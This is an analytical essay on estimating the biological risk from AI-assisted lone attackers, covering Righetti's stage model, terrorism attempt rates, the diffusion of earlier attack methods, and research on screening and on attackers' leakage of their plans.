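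Ability may also be related to intent. Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, partly because they are more aware of the possibility and partly because they are more likely to succeed. Among the reviewers who commented on this, four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to extremism, and two thought the opposite. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise.

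This disagreement matters because differences in attempt rates are the only reason risk and the pool of capable people grow at different speeds. If every group had the same rate and AI didn't change it, the two would grow equally fast, though risk would still not grow in proportion to access.

If attempts become more common as ability rises, the two effects multiply. Righetti tested this by changing only the figures for science graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their laboratory success rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their attempt rate rose to one per million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. A trial of laboratory skills can measure only the first change, so trial results alone could badly understate the risk.

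### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics have long disputed whether this kind of calculation suits terrorism. Figures such as 981,000 people and 12.75% look like measurements but come from multiplying judgements. Righetti acknowledges that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. One reviewer of Righetti's model complained that the process seemed to compound errors, and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

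Anterola and colleagues use the same basic structure but do not put numbers into it for biological attacks. They estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyber attacks in dollars, but for biology they consider the evidence too thin to support a numerical safety threshold, because the modern record contains almost no successful, sophisticated attacks.

The case for using numbers anyway is that people who decide on safeguards have to make these guesses whether or not they write them down. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Numbers also make predictions testable. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold would be wrong if annual losses hardly changed, while a forecast that it will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

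Testing works better for cyber attacks, for which Murray and colleagues developed their method, because losses from them occur every year, while epidemics may never happen. Failed attempts might provide a partial test. If Righetti's attempt rates applied to everyone in the three groups, including people with no chance of success, there would be two or three serious attempts a year worldwide. Investigators could in principle count these, although many would never come to light.

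The complaint about false precision is fair for the decimals, which could be rounded. It is less fair for the intervals, since the one for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help spans a factor of 85. But the intervals are also judgements, which is a more serious weakness. Righetti gives escalation a range of only 10% to 40%, although the experts he surveyed split into two groups over whether a suitable virus is known at all. The true uncertainty could easily be wider than the published intervals.

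The reply about disagreement is stronger, because the model shows which disagreements matter. Righetti attributes most of the width of the intervals for risk without AI help to uncertainty about how often people with doctorates would try and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. Better laboratory trials would reduce neither uncertainty, but they would still help estimate how much AI changes the risk, which is a more modest question than how large the risk is. Even that estimate ranges from a fourfold to a twelvefold increase under the assumptions tried above.

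A careful model of one scenario can also draw attention away from others. An article in TIME argues that AI companies and researchers concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and give far less attention to other dangers. Righetti chose this scenario because lone actors are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. He leaves out states, larger groups and pathogens that don't spread from person to person, and suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

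## How many people attempt mass violence

Researchers estimate attempt rates from records of past violence. These records are fairly good for completed attacks and much worse for attempts, and they include almost no biological attacks of the kind in Righetti's model.

### Lone attackers in the official counts

Western countries had 53 terrorist attacks in 2025, which killed 57 people, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. The index relies on a database of incidents reported in open sources since 2007. It lists 1,449 attacks and 990 deaths in the West over those 19 years, or about 76 attacks and 52 deaths a year. Lone actors carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the past five years.

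That percentage covers neither all attacks nor all deaths, so it is easy to misread. The institute treats two or more plotters as a group, so it doesn't count the father and son who killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney as a lone actor, though Righetti's definition could include them. Those 15 deaths were over a quarter of the West's total for the year. The institute also finds lone actors three times as likely as groups to carry out their plots, so their share of all plots must be smaller than their share of completed attacks. The figure may also be out of date, since Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism spreads as lone wolf attacks dominate the West*, which announced the previous year's index, already gave 93%.

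The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency Europol, counts foiled and failed attacks as well as completed ones. It lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which police foiled 20, three failed and 22 were completed. The completed attacks killed six people. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22, nine of them with a blade. This share is far below 93%, probably because half of the completed attacks were left-wing or anarchist attacks, nearly all in Italy and mainly on buildings and vehicles. Police in the EU also arrested 486 people for terrorist offences, but only about a fifth of them on suspicion of committing or preparing an attack. Many of the others were accused of offences such as spreading propaganda or belonging to a terrorist group.

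Each member state decides under its own law what to report as terrorism. A stabbing by someone from an online group that celebrates violence for its own sake may therefore count as terrorism in one country and ordinary crime in another. The Institute for Economics & Peace includes many attacks with unclear motives in its count. In 2025, 40% of the attacks it counted in the West had no identifiable group or ideology behind them.

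The EU has about 450 million people, so the 12 completed lone-actor attacks come to 0.027 per million people a year. All 45 attacks, including the foiled ones, come to 0.1 per million. Both rates are too high as estimates of mass violence, since most of the lone attackers had only a knife and some of the 45 attacks targeted property.

### Reference classes for an attempt to start an epidemic

The stage model requires a much narrower rate, that of serious attempts to start an epidemic. No dataset records this rate, so Righetti uses reference classes, which are sets of better-recorded events similar enough to serve as a guide, and judges whether epidemic attempts are likely to be more or less common than the events in each class.

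| Event | Population | Events per million people a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline pilots attempting murder-suicide in flight | 333,000 commercial pilots | 0.3 |
| Mass shootings | American adults | 0.08 (public ones only: 0.015) |
| Pursuit of biological agents other than toxins | 21 million science graduates | 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate the president | American adults | 0.0025 |
| Pursuit of CBRN weapons by those who might have chosen an epidemic | 21 million science graduates | 0.002 |
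| Extreme beliefs multiplied by the share who act | American adults | 0.0005 |

The two rows on weapons come closest to the event in question. One database has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and at least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Six or seven graduates in 30 years, out of 21 million, is 0.01 per million a year. But many of the people in that database may never have wanted an epidemic. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons since 1970 and estimated that about 2.5 of them would have chosen an epidemic agent if the biology had been feasible. The only strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, which was too large to count as a lone actor.

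Mass shootings and pilot murder-suicides serve only as ceilings. Righetti thinks epidemic attempts are at least ten times rarer than either.

For the last row, Righetti uses the size of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 Americans hold misanthropic, apocalyptic or radical environmental beliefs that could justify an epidemic if taken to an extreme, and that about 27,000 of them would take the beliefs that far. But hardly anyone who endorses violence commits it. Among Americans on the far right who consider political murder justified, for example, he finds roughly one attack or plot a year for every 22,000 people. Across several causes, the annual rate ranges from one per 6,000 people to one per 600,000. If 10% to 50% of the violent acts by those 27,000 people were attempts at an epidemic, the United States would have about 0.1 attempts a year. He considers this an underestimate,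 since some attackers have no ideology or invent one afterwards.

A survey of 46 experts and 22 practised forecasters gave much higher numbers. The central estimate was that one laboratory biologist in 100,000 and one non-expert in 10 million would make a serious attempt in 2026. The world has about 150,000 such biologists, so the first figure means one or two attempts a year from that group alone. Two respondents said one in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question and treats the survey as an upper bound.

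### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because some attacks are harder than others. A pilot who decides to crash an aircraft already has the means and needs only minutes, while making a virus takes months and usually fails. The estimates also depend on the population used. Dividing all 13 biological cases by the 220 million people in the model, instead of dividing half of them by the number of science graduates, lowers the rate from 0.01 to 0.002 per million. The belief-based estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, so its 90% range spans a factor of 300.

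Experts also disagree about motive. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and an infectious disease could kill the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that don't spread from person to person. But someone acting alone has fewer allies to protect, and may want a weapon because nobody has used it before. Al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out. Several experts Righetti interviewed considered attempts to start an epidemic plausible "once-in-a-generation" events.

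One of the differences comes from a mistake in the study's main text. The rate of assassination plots given there, about 0.1 per million, is forty times the figure in the table above because it was calculated by dividing 32 plots by 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year). The appendix correctly gives the rate as one plot per 400 million person-years, since an average of 175 million adults over almost 80 years makes nearly 14 billion person-years for the 32 plots.

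This matters because the model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the mistaken 0.1 and the 0.01 from the biological cases. The appendix ends with a best guess of 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the model's rate. The official counts also make 0.03 look high, because at that rate science graduates capable of making a virus would try to start an epidemic about as often as people in the EU complete a lone-actor attack of any kind.

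A higher figure may still be justified, because the reference classes give rates for all science graduates, most of whom could never make a virus, while the model applies the rate only to those who could. If ability makes people more likely to try, their rate should be higher than the graduate average, but nobody has shown that it is thirty times as high.

### Ten thousand operators

Suppose that the 10,000 private operators are as violent as Americans in general. Righetti gives the American homicide rate as 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, so there would be 0.5 to 0.8 killings a year, or one every 15 to 24 months. Now suppose instead that they are all science graduates who attempt epidemics at the model's rate of 0.03 per million. They would make 0.0003 attempts a year, or one every 3,300 years. (The earlier figure of 15,000 years counted only the 1,100 operators able to do the laboratory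 work with AI help, at twice this rate.)

So for the same operators, the expected number varies about 2,000-fold depending on the kind of violence. At the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million, the difference would be at least 50,000-fold.

Neither number is a forecast of harm from AI, because most killings probably need no planning that a model could help with, and most epidemic attempts would fail. But the comparison shows the error in predicting catastrophes from the fact that some people are murderous. Even Sotos's seemingly cautious figure of one in a million for ending civilisation is more than thirty times the rate at which science graduates in the model merely attempt an epidemic.

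### What the counts leave out

A person who works on a plot for two months and then gives up usually does not appear in a database of attacks. This is a serious gap for research on AI, because people who gave up when the work got too hard are the ones who might have got further with a patient technical assistant. Police may also keep a foiled plot quiet. In the United States, state and local forces are not required to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves.

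Ricin, a plant poison, suggests how large the gap could be. The United States has had about eight publicly known cases this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti they felt strongly that the true rate of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than thirty times as high. Outsiders can't check these impressions, and intentions are a broader category than incidents. Still, a thirtyfold correction would raise the appendix's 0.001 per million to the model's 0.03. Multiplying the 0.03 by thirty as well would be wrong, because the judgements behind it already make some allowance for hidden attempts.

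Attacks also come in waves that long-run averages don't show. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year during the 2010s, and individuals with no connection to a group carried out half of them. Terrorist attacks of all kinds in the West peaked at 176 in 2017, more than three times the number in 2025. Deaths vary even more than attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 52 attacks in 2024 and 53 in 2025, yet deaths rose from 15 to 57, largely because of a few mass killings. An estimate based on one quiet year could therefore be several times too low, especially if a widely reported attack inspires imitators. Widely reported events don't always inspire imitation, though. The Covid-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

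If researchers observe no attempts in N person-years, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/N attempts per person per year. At a true rate of r, they should expect r × N attempts. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−r × N), which falls to 5% when r × N is 3.

For 10,000 operators watched for three years, N is 30,000, and the limit is 3/30,000, or 100 per million a year, which is higher than the American homicide rate. Three years without an attempt would barely help distinguish a true rate of 0.03 per million from one a thousand times higher. Ruling out a rate as high as 0.03 per million would take 100 million person-years, or 10,000 years of watching the same group.

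The world's roughly 20 million science graduates would take five years to supply the required 100 million person-years if every attempt came to light, and 150 years if only one attempt in thirty did. A few recorded cases pin down the rate little better than none. Two cases are consistent with a true average of between 0.24 and 7.2 over the same period, a thirtyfold range, and any doubt about which cases belong in the count would widen it.

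### Why screening would flag the wrong people

One way to look for the rare attackers among operators is by their personal histories. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested how common the supposed warning signs are in the general population. It surveyed 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, and compared their answers with records of 125 lone-actor terrorists who had planned or carried out attacks between 1990 and 2015. For the most sensitive topics, it used answers from 706 people who were asked directly, because an indirect method designed to protect anonymity gave some negative percentages, which are impossible.

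Many signs were common. Of those 706 people, 19.6% had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, and 10.9% had interacted with extremists online. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or a history of substance abuse. They also had more of the sensitive signs of exposure to extremism, averaging 2.66 compared with 0.72.

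The public reported more of the less sensitive situational problems, such as money worries or a death in the family, with an average of 5.30 against 3.23 for the terrorists. Some of that difference must come from the sources, because the terrorists' histories came largely from court papers and news reports, and journalists rarely mention things like a broken promise. The survey participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole population. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

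Screening for a desire to hurt others would flag about 1,280 of the 10,000 operators. At a rate of 0.03 attempts per million people, only one flagged person in 4.3 million would attempt to start an epidemic that year, even if every future attacker had expressed such a desire.

A combination of signs would do better. The table shows the results for 10,000 operators of a hypothetical test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which is probably much better than any real test.

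| Assumed attempt rate | Expected attackers in a year | Operators flagged | Flagged operators per attacker found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 per million (epidemic attempts) | 0.0003 | 100 | 370,000 |
| 0.1 per million (all terrorist attacks in the EU, including foiled ones) | 0.001 | 100 | 110,000 |
| 30 per million (operators a thousand times as dangerous as in the first row) | 0.3 | 100 | 370 |
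| 1.1% of operators | 110 | 198 | 2 |

In the first row, the test would flag 100 innocent people a year and find one attacker every 3,700 years. The third row allows for the possibility that private hardware attracts people with something to hide, but more than 99% of the flags are still wrong. The flags would be right as often as they are wrong only if more than one operator in a hundred were planning an attack.

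Such a test could still help police sort cases they already know about for another reason, which is where Clemmow and colleagues think statistical methods are most useful. If there were already a 1% chance that someone was planning an attack, based on a coworker's report, a flag from the test would raise the probability to about 48%.

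## What happened when earlier means of attack spread

A proportional model predicts that doubling the number of people who can get a dangerous tool will double the number of attacks. Bomb-making instructions and files for printing guns spread quickly once they were online, so they offer a rough test of whether attacks rise with access. Most adults in rich countries have been able to get a car for decades, so cars offer a rough test of whether the probability of misuse stays fixed, as the model assumes.

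### Bomb-making instructions online

*'I did my bit'* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) reports that people in the United Kingdom downloaded al-Qaeda's English-language magazine 54,723 times in the three months from mid-October 2014, when its practical advice was about bombs. If one download in a thousand had led to a working bomb, about 55 bombings would have followed. Between then and the end of 2017, only one terrorist bombing in Great Britain killed anyone. It killed 22 people in Manchester, and the bomber may have trained in Libya.

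Downloads overstate the number of potential bombers, since journalists, researchers and police read the magazine too. Police also arrested some readers before they could act. But the political scientist Michael Kenney argues that instructions would have been of limited use even to a determined reader. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), he distinguishes technical knowledge, which a manual can set out in explicit steps, from practical skill, a form of tacit knowledge. The internet spreads technical knowledge well but practical skill poorly.

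Kenney based this on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, including interviews with militants, police and intelligence analysts. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he contrasts two British plots. The doctors who attempted car bombings in 2007 could not make their bombs work. The men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 were less educated, but two of them had trained in Pakistan. Plotters also face a dilemma over practice, because they risk being noticed if they rehearse but make mistakes that can alert the police if they don't.

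This evidence comes from interviews and selected cases, so it doesn't show how often self-taught attackers fail. Conway, Parker and Looney note that many academics think online magazines help attackers, while sceptics point out that published bomb recipes contain many errors. Exceptions include the brothers who killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013, who had instructions from the same al-Qaeda magazine. The British figures make a large number of bombings per reader unlikely, but they can't rule out a small effect. One extra bombing in three years could kill 22 people and still be hard to distinguish from chance.

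### Printed guns

In May 2013 an American group published files for a mostly plastic handgun. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded their removal, but copies stayed in circulation. No comparable surge in shootings with printed guns followed. A 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, did involve printed parts. The attacker failed to get into a synagogue and killed two people nearby, but his homemade guns jammed repeatedly.

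Kenney's distinction applies here too. Broekaert and Clarke use printed weapons in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* to illustrate the difference between having a manual and having experience making and testing something. The effect is also small because most Americans who want a gun can buy a better one than they could print. The files mainly help people who can't get a gun any other way, so they should matter more in countries with strict gun laws. The evidence on printed guns is weaker than the record on vehicles, because nobody knows how many downloads became working guns, and American police often count printed guns together with guns assembled from kits.

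### Vehicle attacks

Vehicle attacks rose steeply without a matching rise in access to vehicles. *Vehicle ramming in crowded spaces* (Parineh, Haghani and colleagues, 2026) lists 180 incidents involving crowds between 2001 and 2025, with more than four times as many in the latest decade as in the first. The number of licensed drivers in the United States grew by only about a quarter over the same period. Car ownership soared in China, but *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) places only 20 of the 270 attacks it counts worldwide since 2013 there, compared with 85 in the United States.

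Some of the increase may come from better recording, since journalists have paid more attention to such attacks since 2016. Totals also depend on the definition. *Into the Crowd* (Rodde and Olmstead, 2025) counts only 18 terrorist rammings in the West between January 2014 and March 2025, whereas TRENDS's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks* analyses nearly 800 attacks, most of them everyday crimes such as domestic violence. But better recording can't easily explain the pattern among terrorist attacks, which the press rarely misses. The count in *Into the Crowd* peaks at seven in 2017 and drops from 2018, although cars were just as easy to get.

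Even at the higher recent level, such attacks are very rare. The 85 American cases come to just under 0.03 a year per million licensed drivers. Righetti's model uses about the same rate for epidemic attempts by capable science graduates. A ramming is far easier than an epidemic attempt, so the similarity adds to the doubts about the model's rate. The comparison isn't exact, because many people who want to kill strangers choose a gun or a knife instead of a car.

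### What caused the rise

The dates of vehicle attacks don't fit well with the most common explanation for them, propaganda. Al-Qaeda's magazine recommended the method in 2010, more than four years before the first high-profile cases in Western cities. An Islamic State spokesman made a similar appeal in September 2014. Within weeks a supporter in Canada killed a soldier with a car, but Rodde and Olmstead found no further terrorist ramming in the West until January 2016. Islamic State's magazine took up the subject in November 2016, four months after a truck driver killed 86 people in Nice.

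Another explanation is that attackers turned to vehicles because other weapons had become harder to get. The terrorism researcher Bart Schuurman told Euronews (2025) that the popularity of vehicle attacks in Europe reflects how hard it now is to get guns and explosives. Miller and Hayward accept that tighter security played some part, but point out that governments had been adding protective measures since the 1970s, and rammings became common only in the mid-2010s. A shortage of guns also doesn't explain why the United States has had more of these attacks than any other country.

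Miller and Hayward think imitation explains more. Their database of 125 attacks from 1999 to 2017 shows only scattered cases until 2014, then a wave in Israel and the West Bank, and then another in Europe and North America. The attackers had little in common. They included jihadists, an anti-Muslim extremist and people with no political cause. Rodde and Olmstead also conclude that a deadly, widely reported attack predicts later attacks better than appeals from terrorist leaders do. They base this on the surge that followed the killings in Nice and Berlin.

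Clusters alone don't prove imitation, because a shared cause can produce them too. Islamic State was most influential in the same years, and its decline could account for much of the later fall in jihadist attacks. The attack on worshippers outside a London mosque in June 2017 is better evidence of imitation. Islamic State could hardly have recruited the driver, Darren Osborne, who hated Muslims, but its supporters had given him an example to copy. He described his attack as revenge for the one on London Bridge two weeks earlier, in which jihadists had also used a van.

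Aircraft hijackings followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Jenkins and Butterworth count 28 worldwide in 1968, 84 in 1969 and 303 over the five years to 1972. No hijackers died in 1968 or 1969, but about 18% did in 1972. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. Reducing access probably helped, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the growing danger to hijackers. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest vehicle attacks have not multiplied in the same way because about 27% of attackers die and most of the others can expect a long prison sentence.

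The decline in vehicle attacks is harder to explain. In 2019 the Mineta Transportation Institute could not tell whether an apparent drop that year came from new protective measures or the end of a fashion. According to the University of Kent's *Rise in vehicle attacks a ‘social virus’ spread by media networks*, Miller and Hayward had predicted that vehicle attacks would become less prominent and another form of violence would replace them. They were partly right, since terrorist rammings became rarer. But attacks without a political motive have continued to increase slightly in rich countries, and 27 rammings of all kinds took place worldwide in the nine months to July 2025.

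Vehicle attacks are hard to predict with a proportional model because the probability of misuse per driver rose several times over while the number of drivers hardly changed. An analyst who had measured that probability in 2010 and treated it as fixed would have badly underestimated the number of attacks in 2017. Misuse by private operators could rise in the same way. If one operator carried out a widely reported attack with the help of AI, others might try to copy it, even if nobody new had downloaded a model.

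### Which technologies attackers adopt

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, has proposed a theory of "lethal empowerment" to explain which new technologies violent people adopt. They are likely to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and openly sold. These often belong to a group of new technologies that reinforce one another. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin contrasts such "open" technologies with "closed" ones such as nuclear weapons and radar, which governments could keep to themselves because they were expensive, difficult to develop and secret. She accepts that most terrorists still use familiar weapons, but expects that to change gradually as digital technology spreads.

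Cronin's main historical example, dynamite, is the best evidence that access can matter. Alfred Nobel developed it for industry, and governments were reluctant to restrict something so useful to mines and railways. According to War on the Rocks, Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that supply influenced where people attacked, but it doesn't show how much supply increased the total number of attacks. Industrialization may also explain some of the pattern, since explosives factories tended to be near industrial regions, which had more people and more political conflict.

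Dynamite buyers received a finished explosive, while readers of an online manual still have to do the hardest part of production themselves. If production is the bottleneck, a finished product should increase attacks far more than instructions do, even if the same number of people have access to each.

In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), Deborah Avant objects that almost all of the criteria in Cronin's theory also describe technologies that do a great deal of good, which makes it hard to regulate the dangerous ones without blocking useful innovation. Another weakness is that Cronin chose to study dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle because of their exceptional influence on political violence, so these cases can't show how often an open technology leads to violence. Cronin replies that she also examined explosives that never caught on in the same way, such as guncotton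 and gelignite.

Cars met nearly all of Cronin's criteria for decades before attackers used them in large numbers, so her theory is more useful for identifying technologies that attackers might use than for predicting when attacks will begin or how many there will be. An open-weight model also meets several of the criteria, since it is free, easy to copy and easy to hide, though unlike dynamite it is not itself a weapon.

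### Instructions that answer questions

An obvious objection to Kenney is that a chatbot, unlike a printed manual, can answer questions, explain unfamiliar terms and suggest why something failed. Broekaert and Clarke think it almost certain that more Islamic State supporters will ask chatbots for advice tailored to their own plans, instead of using the fixed guides the group has long published. In Kenney's terms, AI may not give users practical skill directly, but it could help them acquire it after fewer failed rehearsals, which would also give other people fewer chances to notice.

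The nearest historical parallel is human coaching. In the mid-2010s, Islamic State members in Syria and Iraq advised sympathisers abroad through encrypted messages, answering their questions much as a chatbot would. The results were mostly poor. One group in India received coaching for 17 months and still failed to make an explosive, and police who had been intercepting its communications arrested the members. In seven American cases from 2015 and 2016, the only people who died were some of the plotters. But the coaches were often bad advisers, and contact with them sometimes led the police to the plot. A capable model might give better advice, and if it ran on private hardware, nobody else need see the conversation.

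So the failure of earlier manuals doesn't establish what a good tutor would do. Suppose that 20 people a year try a certain kind of attack and one succeeds. A manual that helps none of the others leaves the number of successful attacks at one, however many people download it. A tutor that raised the success rate from one in 20 to one in five would quadruple the number of successful attacks, even if no more people tried. Controlled trials are needed to find out whether AI can do this for difficult practical work. The record of vehicle attacks provides little evidence, because nearly every adult already knew how to drive.

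History also gives little guidance on how soon any effect would appear. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption as clumsy experiments, then refinement, then a sharp rise in effective use. If attackers take up AI in this way, a few quiet years after capable models become free to download would be weak evidence that the danger is small.

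## How often attackers give themselves away

Asking for advice can expose an attacker, as it did some of the sympathisers whom Islamic State coached online. Many people who plan attacks alone still tell a friend, a relative or strangers online something about what they intend. An AI model run by a private operator could replace some of the people who would otherwise hear about a plot.

### What counts as leakage

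Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI introduced the term "leakage" in a 2000 study of school violence, where it covered almost any clue to a student's violent feelings, fantasies or intentions, including drawings and tattoos. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) narrowed the term to telling a third party about an intent to harm a target, which excludes extreme opinions alone and threats made directly to the victim. Attackers of public figures seldom seem to make direct threats. None of the 58 attackers and assassins in two earlier studies had threatened the target or the police beforehand.

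Most later studies of terrorists define disclosure more broadly, so their figures combine attackers who voiced extremist convictions or announced a general intention to hurt someone with those who revealed a specific plan. The police are likely to learn whom to protect only when an attacker reveals a specific plan.

### What the main studies found

Gill and colleagues published the best-known figures in 2014, from a sample of 119 people who had carried out or planned attacks. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examines 55 people in Europe and North America in more detail. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers 120 people in Europe. *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) covers American cases since 1940, including 45 from 2001 to 2013. *An exploratory analysis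 of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) covers 31 Islamic State supporters convicted in the United States, and also quotes the figures from Gill and colleagues used here.

The percentages in the table are shares of everyone in each sample.

| Study | People | Revealed extremist views | Revealed an intention to attack | Revealed specific plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
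| Gill and colleagues | 119 | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 | 86% | 33% (unspecified attack) | 26% |
| Ellis and colleagues | 120 | 46% (leakage of any kind) | 30% | 10% |
| Hamm and Spaaij | 45 | not given | 76% | not given |
| Rose and Morrison | 31 | 74% | 81% | 65% |

The 10% for Europe is derived from Ellis and colleagues, who report that 21% revealed details of a plan, 44% revealed some intention to act, and 35% revealed only their ideology. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the 46% who leaked anything. About 12 of the 120 people therefore shared details of a plan.

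Differences in definition explain much of the spread. Gill and colleagues counted cases in which other people knew of the plot, however they found out, while Schuurman and colleagues counted what attackers communicated. Since 43 of the 55 people in the later study came from the earlier one, the gap between 58% and 26% for specific plans probably comes more from what the researchers counted than from whom they studied. Hamm and Spaaij's "broadcasting intent" is broader still, and includes hints that an attack is imminent, letters to newspapers and remarks to police officers. They say Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, broadcast his intent, whereas Schuurman and colleagues use him as an example of an attacker who avoided leakage.

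The European figure is probably so low because information is missing. Definitions can't explain it, since Ellis and colleagues counted extreme views and unintended clues too. They looked for every plot in 30 countries and relied on public sources, which often lacked details. Schuurman and colleagues, by contrast, ranked the cases from the 2014 study by how much was known about the planning and kept the best documented, where a revealing remark is more likely to be on record.

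The high figures from Rose and Morrison partly reflect the FBI's use of undercover agents and informants. Of the 26 people who leaked, 22 had been in contact with one, and telling that agent or informant about a plot counted as leakage. Most of the 22 had also leaked to someone else, so leaving out disclosures to the FBI would only lower the share who leaked from 84% to 71%. The share who revealed specific plans might fall much more, because attackers mostly told these to people they took for fellow supporters. Also, 19 of the 31 people studied were plotting with one or two others.

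Most lone attackers in well-documented samples reveal their convictions to others, but estimates of how many reveal a specific plan range from a tenth to about two-thirds. The more specific disclosures also tend to happen offline, where people scanning social media won't see them. In the American court cases, 78% of those who expressed support for violence did so online, compared with 35% of those who revealed specifics. Schuurman and colleagues likewise found that attackers expressed 71% of specific intentions offline.

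### From a warning to an intervention

A disclosure can prevent an attack only if someone notices it, takes it seriously and reports it, and the police then believe the report and act in time. Meloy and O'Toole describe failures at almost every step. Weeks before killing Robert Kennedy in 1968, Sirhan Sirhan told a garbage collector that he would do it, and the man did nothing. Matti Saari, who killed ten people at a Finnish college in 2008, had told his half-sister, "Maybe I should go to my school and start shooting." She thought he was joking. The police interviewed Saari the day before the attack about videos of him firing a gun, but let him keep the gun because he had a licence.

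Other warnings come too late. On the morning of a 2013 shooting at Los Angeles airport, the gunman sent alarming messages to his brother. His father called the local police, who called the Los Angeles police. Officers reached the gunman's home within six minutes of that call, but the shooting had begun about 45 minutes earlier. Even repeated reports may not prevent an attack. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review of research on extreme beliefs, notes that the teenager who killed three girls in Southport, England, had been referred to government prevention programmes three times.

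The following chain shows how quickly such losses add up. All the rates are invented.

| Step | Share who pass it | Remaining out of 100 attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker reveals an intention to one person | 60% | 60 |
| That person takes it seriously | 50% | 30 |
| That person reports it | 50% | 15 |
| The police believe the report | 60% | 9 |
| The police act in time | 70% | about 6 |

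Most of these attackers leak their plans to others, but only about six in 100 are stopped as a result. Doubling the share of listeners who report what they hear would raise that to about 13 in 100, while increasing the share of attackers who leak from 60% to 80% would raise it to only about eight.

An attacker who tells more people is also more likely to be reported. In the table, each listener has a 25% chance of both taking the remark seriously and reporting it. If each attacker told three people who reacted independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and the police would stop about 15 attackers instead of six. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people are less likely to act when they know or assume that others have heard the same thing.

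Detection also depends on who is watching. Ellis and colleagues found no significant difference in leakage between religious and right-wing plotters. But among plotters caught before an attack, intelligence work uncovered 88% of the religious cases, while 40% of the right-wing plotters were caught by chance. One of them came to police attention by urinating on a railway platform. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the intelligence services were better at looking for religious plots.

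The police can't act on every remark, because far more people make threats than carry them out, as Schuurman and colleagues note. In 1966 a student, Charles Whitman, told a university psychiatrist about a fantasy of shooting people from the campus tower, and five months later he did so, killing 14. The psychiatrist, who had not reported the remark, said afterwards that other students often made similar ones. Warnings are much easier to recognise in hindsight. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) found 72% of the signs on a standard checklist in the history of the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, but they already knew what he had done. Meloy and O'Toole point out that research on leakage has lacked comparison groups, so it doesn't show how often people say the same things and then hurt nobody.

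### Years between preparation and arrest

In US federal cases since 1980, lone actors stayed free for an average of more than 1,900 days between their first known act of preparation and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of terrorist groups (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2014, *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*).

The five-year average covers more than the planning of a single attack. Smith and colleagues found no difference in how long lone actors and groups spent planning. Lone actors made up only 6% of the terrorists but were responsible for 65 of the 264 incidents. If the 6% applies to the 314 people indicted, about 19 people account for those 65 incidents, or more than three each on average, so some of them must have attacked repeatedly before anyone caught them. A few people who avoid capture for many years can also raise the average a lot. If nine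 people lasted one year and a tenth lasted 17, as Kaczynski did, the average would be 2.6 years. Federal indictments also leave out attackers who die in their first attack, and including them would probably lower the average.

Even so, lone actors seem harder to catch. They averaged 2.49 recorded acts of preparation per incident, compared with 8.42 for groups, whose members have to meet. If each act had a 5% chance of attracting attention, the police would have about a 12% chance of noticing a lone actor's preparations and a 35% chance of noticing a group's.

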